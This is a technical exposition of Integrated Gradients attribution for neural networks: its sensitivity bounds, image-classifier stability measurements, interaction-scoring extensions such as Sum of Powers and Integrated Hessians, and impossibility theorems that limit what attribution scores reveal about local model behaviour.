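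The first part comes from changing the factor in front of the IG integral. The average derivative is at most $M$, so this part is at most $M$ times the distance between $x$ and $z$. The second part comes from moving the line. Both lines start at the baseline, so at time $t$ they are $t$ times as far apart as their endpoints. The derivatives there differ by at most $L$ times that separation, and averaging $t$ from 0 to 1 gives the factor of one half. The remaining factor, $|a_i-b_i|$, is the largest possible distance between $z_i$ and its baseline value.

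*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) differentiates the IG scores with respect to the input and gets the same two parts. The first, the average derivative, affects only how an input's score responds to changes in that input. The second contains second derivatives and also links the score to every other input.

The softplus version of the maximum shows how large this second part can be. At $\alpha=100$ and input $(1,1)$, the score of $y_1$ rises at a rate of 13 as $y_1$ increases, with 0.5 from the average derivative and 12.5 from the second derivatives. It falls at a rate of 12.5 as $y_2$ increases. Between $(1,1.01)$ and $(1.01,1)$, the scores go from (0.380, 0.626) to (0.626, 0.380), so each changes by 0.246. With inputs limited to the range from 0 to 1.01, $M$ is at most 1 and $L$ is 50, so the theorem's constant is 26.25 and the bound on each change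 is 0.371. As $\alpha$ grows, $L$ grows in proportion and the bound becomes useless, which is unavoidable because the scores for the maximum itself jump.

### Measurements on image classifiers

For large networks, nobody can compute $M$ and $L$ exactly, so researchers measure sensitivity directly. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, tested six ImageNet classifiers on 100 images. They computed IG with 200 steps and a black baseline, then randomly changed each image 50 times, altering each input value by at most 0.1. For each image, they recorded the largest ratio of the relative change in the scores to the relative change in the image. A ratio of 30 means, for example, that a 1% change in the image changed the scores by 30%.

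They also searched for the most damaging changes of the same maximum size that left the predicted label the same:

| Network | Activation function | Random changes | Deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 30.3 | 117.3 |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU and smooth functions | 23.1 | 40.6 |
| EfficientNet | Swish | 18.8 | 65.0 |
| EVA-02 | Swish | 134.2 | 65.5 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 20.6 | 52.3 |
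| DeiT3 | GELU | 42.1 | 77.7 |

The figure for deliberate changes to EVA-02 can be lower because the search maximised the change in the pattern of the scores, not the ratio, so it did not necessarily find the largest ratio.

Smooth activation functions don't reliably make IG steadier. The networks with the lowest and highest ratios under random changes both use swish. This is consistent with the theorem, since a smooth network can still have a very large $L$.

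Myana and colleagues propose an alternative to IG, called ERIG, whose ratios under random changes are only 0.8 to 4.9. At each step along the line, ERIG divides the change in output among the pixels using weights that depend on their squared derivatives. A temperature setting, which they fix at 3, makes these weights more equal. ERIG also did better than IG on all six networks in a test that reveals the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the model's confidence.

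Some of this steadiness comes from giving up the dummy axiom, because a pixel with a derivative of zero still has a positive weight. For the function $f(y_1, y_2) = y_1$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, ERIG gives 0.583 to $y_1$ and 0.417 to $y_2$, which the function ignores. An extremely high temperature would give every pixel the same score, so the scores would be very steady but uninformative.

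Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, found less reason to replace IG. They tested six older networks on 64 images each, with ten random changes of at most 0.02 per image. They scaled each set of scores to length 1 and divided the largest change in the scores by the size of the change in the image. The median for IG ranged from 0.038 on Inception-v3 to 0.092 on ResNet-50. These figures and the ratios in the table are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. Their method, FRInGe, replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model's predicted probabilities. IG was steadier than FRInGe on four of the six networks, and on Inception-v3 FRInGe's median was almost three times IG's.

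High sensitivity may also come from the model. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of at most 0.05 to an image, and the model misclassified about half of the noisy images. At 0.06 it misclassified 85%. When the output changes that much, completeness requires the scores to change too, and unchanged scores would be wrong. Kiourti and colleagues therefore propose comparing explanations only for nearby inputs whose logits for the predicted label are also close. This restriction would exclude some of IG's measured sensitivity, but not its jump for the maximum, because the output there is 1.01 at both inputs.

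## Integrated gradients as the order-one member of larger families

IG scores each input separately, so its scores can't show which inputs interact. At $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, $y_1+y_2$ and $2y_1y_2$ both receive the scores (1, 1), even though each input adds 1 independently in the sum and neither adds anything on its own in the product. Methods that also score groups of inputs can distinguish these functions, and several of them reduce to IG when groups are limited to one input.

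### Pure interactions

An *interaction method of order $k$* gives a score to every group of at most $k$ inputs. Order one is ordinary attribution. Completeness means that the scores of all the nonempty groups add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. The empty group can be given the score $F(x')$. The number of scores grows quickly, and a 100 by 100 image already has almost 50 million pairs of pixels.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn decide what a group's score should measure by starting with functions for which the answer seems clear. A *pure interaction* of a group $S$ is a function that depends on exactly the inputs in $S$ and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. Every monomial in the distances from the baseline is a pure interaction of the inputs that appear in it. For instance, if the baseline is zero, $y_1^2y_2y_3$ is a pure interaction of all three inputs.

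Any function is a sum of pure interactions of different groups, and there is only one such sum. Let $x_T$ be the point where the inputs in $T$ have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. The part that belongs to $S$ is then

$$\phi_S(F)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}F(x_T).$$

This is the inclusion–exclusion formula. For two inputs it gives

$$\phi_{\{1,2\}}(F)=F(x_{\{1,2\}})-F(x_{\{1\}})-F(x_{\{2\}})+F(x').$$

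Subtracting both single-input outputs removes the baseline output twice, so the last term puts it back once.

Take $F=5+y_1^2+3y_2+y_1y_2^2$ at $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline. The output is 5 at the baseline, 9 when only $y_1$ is set to 2, 8 when only $y_2$ is set to 1, and 14 when both are set. The single inputs therefore contribute 4 and 3, and the pair contributes $14-9-8+5=2$, which is the value of $y_1y_2^2$, the only term that contains both inputs.

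Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that a method that may score groups of every size must use this formula if it meets four conditions. The method must be complete. A group must score zero if it contains an input that $F$ ignores. A group must also score zero if $F$ stays constant while only that group's inputs leave their baseline values. Adding to $F$ a function for which a group scores zero must not change that group's score.

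The proof is by induction on the size of the group $S$. Let $F_S$ be the function $F$ with every input outside $S$ held at its baseline. The difference $F-F_S$ is zero whenever every input outside $S$ is at its baseline, so $S$ has a score of zero for $F-F_S$ and the same score for $F$ and $F_S$. If $S$ is a single input, $F_S$ depends only on that input, so completeness fixes the score. If $S$ is larger, the earlier steps have fixed the scores of all its smaller subgroups, so completeness leaves one possible score for $S$. The proof uses neither continuity nor full linearity.

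For the polynomial $2y_1+y_1^2y_2+y_1^2y_2y_3$ at $(1,2,3)$, the formula assigns 2 to $\{1\}$, 2 to $\{1,2\}$ and 6 to $\{1,2,3\}$. But $n$ inputs form $2^n-1$ groups, so in practice a user has to stop at pairs or perhaps triples. At order two, the 6 assigned to $\{1,2,3\}$ has to go to smaller groups, and the methods differ in how they divide it.

### Two ways to divide what is too large

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) extends the Shapley value to groups of inputs. At order $k$, the index assigns a pure interaction of at most $k$ inputs to the group of those inputs, and splits a larger one equally among its subgroups of exactly $k$ inputs. At order one, the index is the Shapley value. At order two, the 6 units from the polynomial's three-way interaction are split into 2 for each pair, so the scores are 2 for $\{1\}$, 4 for $\{1,2\}$, and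 2 each for $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$.

*Technical Note* (2020), a short paper on interactions in games, presents the index as an average over all orders of switching on the inputs. For a group of $k$ inputs, one switches on everything that precedes the whole group, then applies the inclusion–exclusion formula to the group. For example, with the pair $\{2,3\}$, switching on $y_2$ and $y_3$ together produces the 6 units only if $y_1$ is already on. Since $y_1$ comes before both in a third of the orders, the average is 2.

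This rule rests on the *interaction distribution* axiom, under which a pure interaction contributes nothing to any strict subgroup with fewer than $k$ inputs (*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, 2024). The same paper notes that the method remains complete when the orders have unequal weights, so completeness doesn't require the equal split.

*Sum of Powers*, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn introduce, keeps the restriction to groups of size $k$ but lets the exponents decide the shares. Let $M$ be a monomial with exponents $m_1,\dots,m_n$ that sum to $|m|$, and let $s$ be the number of inputs that appear in it. If $s\le k$, the group of those inputs receives all of $M(x)$. If $s>k$, each subgroup $T$ of $k$ of those inputs receives

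$$\frac{1}{\binom{s-1}{k-1}}\;\frac{\sum_{i\in T}m_i}{|m|}\;M(x),$$

and every other group receives nothing. The binomial coefficient is there because each input belongs to $\binom{s-1}{k-1}$ of the subgroups. Its exponent is counted that many times, and dividing by the coefficient makes the shares add up to one.

When $k=1$, the subgroup is a single input and the coefficient is 1, so the share is $m_i/|m|$, which is the exponent rule of IG. Both rules attribute a monomial in one input entirely to that input.

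At $k=2$, the monomial $y_1^2y_2y_3$ has $s=3$, so the coefficient is 2. The exponents sum to 3 for $\{1,2\}$, 3 for $\{1,3\}$ and 2 for $\{2,3\}$, and dividing by $2\times4$ gives shares of $\tfrac38$, $\tfrac38$ and $\tfrac14$. The 6 units are therefore split into 2.25, 2.25 and 1.5. With the two smaller terms added, the polynomial's scores are 2 for $\{1\}$, 4.25 for $\{1,2\}$, 2.25 for $\{1,3\}$ and 1.5 for $\{2,3\}$. This method gives more of the 6 units to each pair that includes the squared input than to the remaining pair, whereas the equal split gives all three pairs the same amount.

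### Building Sum of Powers from IG

The rule covers only polynomials. For other functions, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn construct Sum of Powers from IG and the Shapley–Taylor index.

The simplest case is a pair of inputs, $i$ and $j$, whose score is the sum of two terms. The IG score of input $i$ depends on the point at which it is computed, so it is itself a function of the inputs, $\mathrm{IG}_i$. The first term is the Shapley value of input $j$ for $\mathrm{IG}_i$ instead of $F$. It measures how much $\mathrm{IG}_i$ changes when input $j$ switches on, with input $i$ held at its actual value, averaged over the orders in which the inputs other than $i$ can switch on. The second term is the same quantity with $i$ and $j$ swapped.

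For the pair $\{1,2\}$ in the running example, switching on $y_2$ raises the IG score of $y_1$ by 1.333 if $y_3$ is off and by 4.333 if $y_3$ is on, with an average of 2.833. Switching on $y_1$ raises the IG score of $y_2$ by 0.667 or 2.167, with an average of 1.417. The two averages sum to 4.25, as the rule requires.

For a group $S$ of $k\ge2$ inputs, the definition is

$$\mathrm{SP}^k_S(F)=\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{ST}^{-i}_{S\setminus\{i\}}\big(\mathrm{IG}_i(F)\big).$$

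Here $\mathrm{ST}^{-i}$ is the Shapley–Taylor index of order $k-1$ for the other $n-1$ inputs, with input $i$ fixed at its actual value. Groups of fewer than $k$ inputs receive $\phi_S(F)$.

At $k=1$ this would require a Shapley–Taylor index of order zero, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define the order-one member to be IG. It therefore has IG's linearity, division rule and continuity, and these need no further proof. At higher orders IG is only one part of the construction, so one has to check that each property still holds after the second operation.

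Combining IG with the Shapley–Taylor index preserves linearity. IG is linear at every point, and the Shapley–Taylor index is a sum, with fixed weights, of a function's values at partly switched inputs. Applying one linear operation after another gives a linear operation.

For the division rule, apply the construction to a monomial $M$ in $s\ge k$ inputs, and let $S$ be a group of $k$ of them. IG multiplies $M$ by $m_i/|m|$ wherever one computes it, so $\mathrm{IG}_i(M)$ is the same monomial with a smaller coefficient. Once input $i$ is fixed, what remains is a pure interaction of the other $s-1$ inputs. The Shapley–Taylor index splits it equally among $\binom{s-1}{k-1}$ groups, one of which is $S\setminus\{i\}$. That group's share is therefore

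$$\frac{1}{\binom{s-1}{k-1}}\,\frac{m_i}{|m|}\,M(x),$$

and adding these shares over all $i$ in $S$ gives the rule. When $s=k$, the coefficient is 1 and the exponents in $S$ sum to $|m|$, so $S$ receives everything.

A group of size $k$ that contains an input missing from $M$ gets zero, because $\mathrm{IG}_i(M)$ is zero when $i$ is the missing input, and switching on any other missing member never changes $\mathrm{IG}_i(M)$. For groups smaller than $k$, the inclusion–exclusion formula gives $M(x)$ to the group of exactly the inputs in $M$ and zero to the rest.

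Continuity passes through as well. Let $G_1,G_2,\dots$ have C1 convergence to $F$. The lines from the baseline to the partly switched inputs all stay inside the box, so the IG scores converge at each of those inputs. Sum of Powers combines finitely many such scores and outputs with fixed weights, and it converges too. There is even an explicit bound for pairs. If the first derivatives of two functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the box, the scores of the pair $\{i,j\}$ differ by at most

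$$2\varepsilon\,\big(|x_i-x'_i|+|x_j-x'_j|\big),$$

because each half of the score averages differences between two IG scores.

By the same argument as for IG, Sum of Powers is the only order-$k$ method that is linear, follows the Sum of Powers rule on monomials and is continuous in this sense. The published theorem uses the Taylor continuity condition instead, so the gap in that condition affects it at every order.

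The construction is also linked to IG in a way that can't be seen from the final scores. For $y_1$, the half-scores that come from its own IG score are 2.833 for the pair with $y_2$ and 1.5 for the pair with $y_3$. Together with the 2 units that $y_1$ contributes alone, they add up to 6.333, its IG score. This happens at order two for every function, because the Shapley values of the other inputs add up to the total rise in $\mathrm{IG}_i$ as those inputs switch on. If the halves were kept separate, a user could therefore see how much of each IG score comes from the input alone and how much from each pair. Adding the halves loses this information, and dividing every pair's score equally between its members gives $y_1$ only 5.25.

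### Integrated Hessians

An older method extends IG by applying it to its own output. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021) proposed it in *Explaining Explanations* under the name *Integrated Hessians*, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. Since $\mathrm{IG}_i(F)$ is a function of the inputs, it has IG scores of its own. The score that it gives to input $j$ measures how much $j$ contributed to the score of $i$:

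$$\Gamma_{ij}=\mathrm{IG}_j\big(\mathrm{IG}_i(F)\big).$$

For two different inputs, this works out to

$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,\frac{\partial^2F}{\partial y_i\,\partial y_j}\big(x'+st(x-x')\big)\,ds\,dt.$$

The first use of IG averages $\partial F/\partial y_i$ over points a fraction $s$ of the way along the line. The factor $s$ appears because moving the end of the line moves such a point $s$ times as far. The factor $t$ appears because the second use of IG evaluates the first at points a fraction $t$ of the way to $x$, where input $i$ has changed by only that fraction of its total change. When $i=j$, the product rule adds a term with a first derivative.

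The score of the pair $\{i,j\}$ is $\Gamma_{ij}+\Gamma_{ji}$, and the score of the single input $i$ is $\Gamma_{ii}$. On a monomial, each use of IG multiplies by one input's exponent divided by $|m|$, so the pair receives a fraction $2m_im_j/|m|^2$ of the value and the single input receives $m_i^2/|m|^2$. These fractions are the terms in the expansion of $(m_1+\dots+m_n)^2$, each divided by $|m|^2$, so they add up to one.

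Janizek and colleagues mentioned that one could apply IG $k$ times but didn't pursue it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do, by adding up the results of all sequences of $k$ applications that use exactly the inputs in a given group. This corresponds to expanding $(m_1+\dots+m_n)^k$. When $k=1$, the method is IG.

Under Integrated Hessians, the running example's term $y_1^2y_2$ gives 0.889 to $\{1\}$, 0.222 to $\{2\}$ and 0.889 to the pair. The largest term spreads over all six groups. The table compares the totals with those of the other methods:

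| Order-two scores at (1, 2, 3) | Shapley–Taylor | Sum of Powers | Integrated Hessians | Augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 2 | 4.389 | 3.5 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0.597 | 0.375 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| {1, 2} | 4 | 4.25 | 2.389 | 3.5 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn object that Integrated Hessians gives part of a pure pair interaction to single inputs. For $y_1y_2$ at $(1,1)$, it gives a quarter to each input and half to the pair, although neither input changes the output without the other. In the running example, it gives $y_2$ alone a score of 0.597, yet moving only $y_2$ away from the baseline leaves the output at zero. They therefore propose a *baseline test for interactions*, which requires a method of order $k$ to assign a pure interaction of at most $k$ inputs entirely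 to the group of those inputs.

Janizek and colleagues describe $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the main effect of an input after subtracting its interactions with all others. This is accurate if the input interacts with no others, since $\Gamma_{ii}$ then equals its IG score, but it is misleading for a product. For example, the function $y_1+y_2-2y_1y_2$, a simple version of "exclusive or", equals 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 when both are on. At $(1,1)$, IG gives (0, 0), the same scores as when both inputs are off. Integrated Hessians reveals the conflict, giving 0.5 for each input and −1 for the pair. But switching on either input alone raises the output by 1, so the accurate figures are 1 for each input and −2 for the pair, which Sum of Powers gives.

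Janizek and colleagues had compared their method with the Shapley–Taylor index and defended theirs on other grounds. For each input, the scores $\Gamma_{ij}$ add up over $j$ to its IG score, so the interactions explain the attributions. For $y_1$, the sum is 4.389 plus half of 2.389 and half of 1.5, or 6.333. The Shapley–Taylor index has no such link to IG, and they called the choice between the two properties subjective. But Sum of Powers has both properties, since the half-scores inside it add up to IG in the same way and its scores also pass the baseline test.

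Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also repair the older method. Their *augmented* version first gives every pure interaction of at most $k$ inputs to its own group, then applies Integrated Hessians only to what is left. In the running example, that is only the largest term, so $\{1\}$ receives its own 2 units and 1.5 more. The inputs $y_2$ and $y_3$ still get 0.375 each. This passes the baseline test because the amount comes from an interaction of three inputs, but interaction distribution would rule it out. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think that sending everything to the largest groups helps when searching for strong interactions of size $k$, and that the repeated method is better for giving weight to interactions of every size up to $k$.

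Both versions are linear because repeated IG and the inclusion–exclusion formula are linear, and each has its own rule for dividing monomials. At order one, the augmented version is also IG, because it assigns monomials in one input to that input and divides the others as IG does.

So someone who accepts every argument for IG still has to choose how to score pairs. Sum of Powers, Integrated Hessians, its augmented version and any weighted average of the three all have IG as their order-one member. One could also divide large monomials among pairs in proportion to the *product* of their exponents. The 6 units would then be split into 2.4, 2.4 and 1.2, and the corresponding rule for single inputs would again be the exponent rule. The baseline test excludes Integrated Hessians and interaction distribution excludes the augmented version, but the product rule passes both tests on polynomials.

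Sum of Powers is a better continuous counterpart of the Shapley–Taylor index than Integrated Hessians, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* presents in that role. Integrated Hessians resembles a different discrete method, which applies the Shapley value to itself. Both methods divide a pure pair into a quarter, a quarter and a half.

### Where second derivatives cause trouble

Linearity and a division rule survive the repeated use of IG, but C1 continuity doesn't. Integrated Hessians depends on second derivatives, and two functions can have nearly equal first derivatives and very different second ones. An example is

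$$h(y)=\frac{1}{N^2}\cos\big(N(y_1-y_2)\big).$$

The first derivatives of $h$ are never larger than $1/N$, so $h$ converges to zero in C1 as $N$ grows. On the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, however, its mixed second derivative is 1 for every $N$. Integrated Hessians gives 0.5 to the pair and −0.25 to each input, however large $N$ is. Adding $h$ to $y_1+y_2$ therefore creates an apparent interaction of 0.5, even though at $N=1{,}000$ it changes no output by more than a millionth. Sum of Powers gives the pair at most $4/N^2$.

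The uniqueness theorem for Integrated Hessians needs a stronger convergence, in which the derivatives up to order $k$ also converge, and it covers only functions whose derivatives up to that order are continuous. For these functions the proof is the same, because Bernstein's polynomials also approximate the higher derivatives.

ReLU networks are outside the class, and the failure is severe for them. Their slopes are constant between kinks, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and software that uses these derivatives reports no interaction between any two inputs. For example, with a zero baseline and the input $(1,1)$, the function $F=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1+y_2-1)$ outputs 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so the whole change in output is a pure interaction between the two inputs.

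With the second derivatives set to zero, only the first-derivative term in $\Gamma_{11}$ and $\Gamma_{22}$ remains. The first derivatives are 1 where $st>\tfrac12$ and 0 elsewhere. That region of the unit square has an area of $(1-\ln2)/2$, or about 0.153, so each input scores 0.153 and the pair scores zero. The total is 0.307 instead of 1, so completeness fails, and using more steps would not restore it.

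Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, its smooth approximation, before they compute the scores. The second derivative of softplus is a spike at ReLU's kink. As the sharpness $\alpha$ grows, the spike gets taller and narrower, but the area under it stays at 1, so the kink's contribution doesn't vanish. In the limit, the pair's score is $\tfrac12\ln2$, or 0.347, and each input's is 0.327. The scores again sum to 1, but the single inputs still receive almost two thirds of the total, even though the function is a pure interaction.

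A narrow spike is easy to miss with a finite number of points. For a network with one layer, Janizek and colleagues prove a bound on the number of points needed that grows with the square of the sharpness. In tests on random networks with 5 and 10 layers, smoother versions also converged sooner. They generally needed fewer than 300 points, and about 50 were often enough. A user has to balance two errors, because a very smooth version is easier to integrate but less like the network that made the prediction.

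Sum of Powers gives the pair in this example a score of 1 and each single input a score of 0. It needs no smoothing because it never differentiates twice. It uses only IG at partly switched inputs, which is well defined for ReLU networks as long as the line from the baseline to each such input avoids the kinks almost everywhere.

The method takes a lot of computation, because an exact calculation needs the IG scores at every partly switched input, and with 20 inputs there are more than a million of these. As with the Shapley value, averaging over a random sample of orders would reduce the work, but the partly switched inputs would be just as unrealistic. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report no experiments with the method, so its practical value is still unknown.

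### Tests of Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues did test Integrated Hessians, on networks that are small by current standards. They first compared its speed with that of other methods, computing all pairwise scores for 1,000 examples with 5, 50 and 500 inputs on a network with five layers of 128 units. Integrated Hessians was slower than some simple methods when there were few inputs, but it scaled better. A sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, an older index related to the Shapley–Taylor index, would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours with 500 inputs.

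To measure accuracy, the researchers needed data with known interactions. They drew ten independent Gaussian inputs and made each label a weighted sum of 20 interactions, chosen from the 45 possible pairs. A three-layer network learned the labels almost perfectly. Each method then ranked the pairs, and the researchers destroyed the top-ranked interactions one at a time, multiplying each one's term in the labels by random noise. After each step they retrained the network five times. If a ranking is good, the error rises quickly, because the largest interactions are destroyed first.

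They repeated the test with five kinds of interaction: the product, maximum and minimum of two inputs, and the cosine and hyperbolic tangent of their sum. Integrated Hessians beat all four methods that don't come from game theory, including the plain Hessian at the actual input. It performed about as well as the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley–Taylor index, with much less computation.

This test can't settle the objection about pure pairs, at least for products. With a zero baseline, Integrated Hessians scores every product of two inputs at exactly half its value, so the ranking is still correct even though every score is wrong. The 2020 preprint of *Explaining Explanations* has another comparison with the same limitation. For a sum of ten products with coefficients between 1 and 10 in size, the rank correlation with the true interactions on single examples was 0.991 for Integrated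 Hessians, 0.992 for the exact Shapley interaction index, and 0.008 for the plain Hessian.

When maxima and minima replaced the products, the correlations fell to 0.313 and 0.271. Part of the reason may be that the test seems to have counted the whole value of $\max(y_1,y_2)$ as true interaction, although one input alone can produce most of it. Integrated Hessians also has difficulty with this function. The straight path from a zero baseline to $(1,3)$ touches the kink only at the baseline, so the method gives all 3 units to $y_2$ and nothing to the pair. The inclusion–exclusion formula gives 1 to $y_1$, 3 to $y_2$ and −1 to the pair, because the inputs' separate effects add up to 4 but the maximum is 3. Smoothing the kink with softplus makes no difference here in the limit.

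Applications show why people still want such scores. Janizek and colleagues trained two models to judge the sentiment of film reviews and gave both the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, rated it positive with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch rated it negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". This suggests that only DistilBERT had learned how negation works. Scores for individual words would show this difference less directly.

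Other interactions arose because the output levels off as the model becomes certain. In "a bad, terrible, awful movie", the negative adjectives interacted positively. The model was already almost certain after one of them, so each further adjective added less than it would have alone. The positive interaction therefore doesn't mean that the model read the adjectives as praise.

They also examined a model that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs, trained on 12,362 measurements with 1,235 inputs. IG ranked the presence of the drug Venetoclax as the most important input, but its score varied widely from sample to sample. Integrated Hessians traced some of this variation to a strong negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin. Separate data confirmed that this pair works less well than the drugs' individual effects would suggest. This confirmation is better evidence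 for the method than an explanation that only looks plausible, though it concerns a single pair.

### From pairs to regions of an image

An image has too many pairs of pixels for anyone to inspect, and a single pair seldom means much. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses second derivatives only to find groups of pixels, and scores the groups by a different method.

The search starts from the pixel with the highest IG score in a region outlined by Segment Anything, a general image segmentation model. The procedure adds pixels whose mixed second derivative with the starting pixel exceeds 0.5, then continues from the strongest of these until the group is full. Each explanation consists of five groups, each with up to 2,000 pixels for ImageNet photographs or 3,000 for CUB, a dataset of bird species. Mehrotra and colleagues found that softplus produced noisy patterns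 of interaction, so they smoothed ReLU with a different function.

To score a group, the method takes the derivative of the output in the direction of that group's change from the baseline, ignores its sign, and averages it along the straight line. It repeats this for random subgroups and adds up the results. Unlike the inclusion–exclusion formula, this sum has no alternating signs, so it measures a group's overall influence rather than a pure interaction. For $y_1+y_2$, the pair would get a positive score, although the search would not have selected it. The scores also aren't linear, although the paper lists linearity among their axioms. A model and its negative both receive positive scores, but the sum of the two models is zero everywhere, so it scores zero.

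The main experiment covered 1,000 correctly classified images. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels with values estimated from their surroundings and measured how much accuracy fell, with higher figures for larger falls. They also ran a version that starts each search from a random pixel instead of the one with the highest IG score:

| Dataset and network | IG | H-Sets, random start | H-Sets |
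|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

H-Sets beat IG in all eight cases, by a wide margin for two of the networks on ImageNet and by 0.05 or less on CUB. With random starting pixels, it did worse than IG in four cases, so much of its performance depends on using order-one scores to select those pixels.

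The contribution of the second derivatives is less clear. On ImageNet with MobileNetV3, the result stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold for an interaction was raised from 0.1 to 0.8. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to this setting. The narrow range could also mean that the strength of the interactions matters little for this test, and that a compact group of pixels around a high IG score would do nearly as well. The search is slow compared with IG. For VGG16 on CUB, an explanation took 15.8 seconds with one group and 25 seconds with five.

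## What the properties establish about usefulness

Linearity, the exponent rule and continuity ensure that IG accounts consistently for a difference in output. A consistent account may or may not help with what people usually want an explanation for, such as predicting what the model will do with a slightly different input, finding a fault in the model or changing its behaviour.

A function of one input shows the difference. Let $F(y)=4y-3y^2$, with actual value 1 and baseline 0. The output rises from 0 to 1, so IG gives $y$ a score of +1, as any complete method must. But the slope at $y=1$ is −2, and raising $y$ to 1.1 lowers the output to 0.77. The slope falls steadily from 4 at the baseline to −2 at the input, and the IG score is its average over that range. The score correctly measures how much the move from 0 to 1 added, but a loan applicant who took it as a reason to raise $y$ further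 would be worse off.

*Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) likewise argues that the features with the highest Shapley values are often not the ones to change to get a different decision, so acting on these values can be counterproductive.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned examples like this into a general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They imagine a user who wants to know how the output changes when one input varies within a small range around its actual value, say from 0.9 to 1.1. The user must choose between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls", using only the attribution scores.

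Two numbers measure how well the user's rule works. *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability $p$ has a specificity of $1-p$ and a sensitivity of $p$, which add up to 1. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method can do better:

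$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le1.$$

It assumes that the baseline lies outside the window and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that follow either hypothesis inside the window and continue in straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition when the hypotheses consist of straight pieces.

Two models are enough for the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual value 1. Model A outputs $y$ everywhere. Model B outputs $2-y$ inside the window, and to the left of the window it rises in a straight line from 0 at the baseline to 1.1 at $y=0.9$. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so in both models $y$ gets a score of 1 and every other input gets 0. A rule that uses only these scores must reject with the same probability $p$ in both cases. Its sensitivity is then at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. Changing B's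 output at the baseline could give $y$ any other score in B without altering B's behaviour in the window.

Bilodeau and colleagues use "linear" in a narrower sense than the rest of this account of IG. They require only that, when a model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input receives the score of its own function. Together with completeness, this fixes the score at that function's change between the baseline and the input. *Guided Integrated Gradients* meets the condition even though it isn't additive, because a function of one input contributes its total change along any path. Giving up additivity in this way therefore doesn't avoid Bilodeau and colleagues' result.

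The theorem also does not depend on the exponent rule or on continuity, because the models in its proof contain no products of different inputs and involve no limits. It therefore applies to both IG and the Shapley value. The problem comes from using these scores to answer questions about the model's behavior near an input, when completeness ties them to a distant baseline.

### How much worse than the worst case?

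The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in the class, but it doesn't show that the scores are uninformative for the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages. They consider the functions $ay^n-y$ at $y=1$, where $a$ is a standard normal variable, and find that the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time, provided that the average of $y^n$ over the baselines is between one half and 1.

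The proof also holds only if the baselines average zero, a condition missing from the published statement. With $n=2$ and equally weighted baselines of −0.8 and 0.8, the signs disagree 31% of the time. With 0.8 as the only baseline, they disagree 2% of the time, although the published condition still holds. With a baseline of 0, they disagree 15% of the time. The models and the question are the same in each case, so these differences come entirely from the baseline.

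Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and examined 20 test examples for each. In one task, they varied a feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the average output was higher when the feature was above its actual value or below it. A method did well if it gave high scores to features whose increase raised the output. The other task was to identify features whose variation changed the output unusually strongly, using only the size of the score.

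They published curves of sensitivity against specificity instead of summary figures. The curves for IG and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the plain derivative, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat chance.

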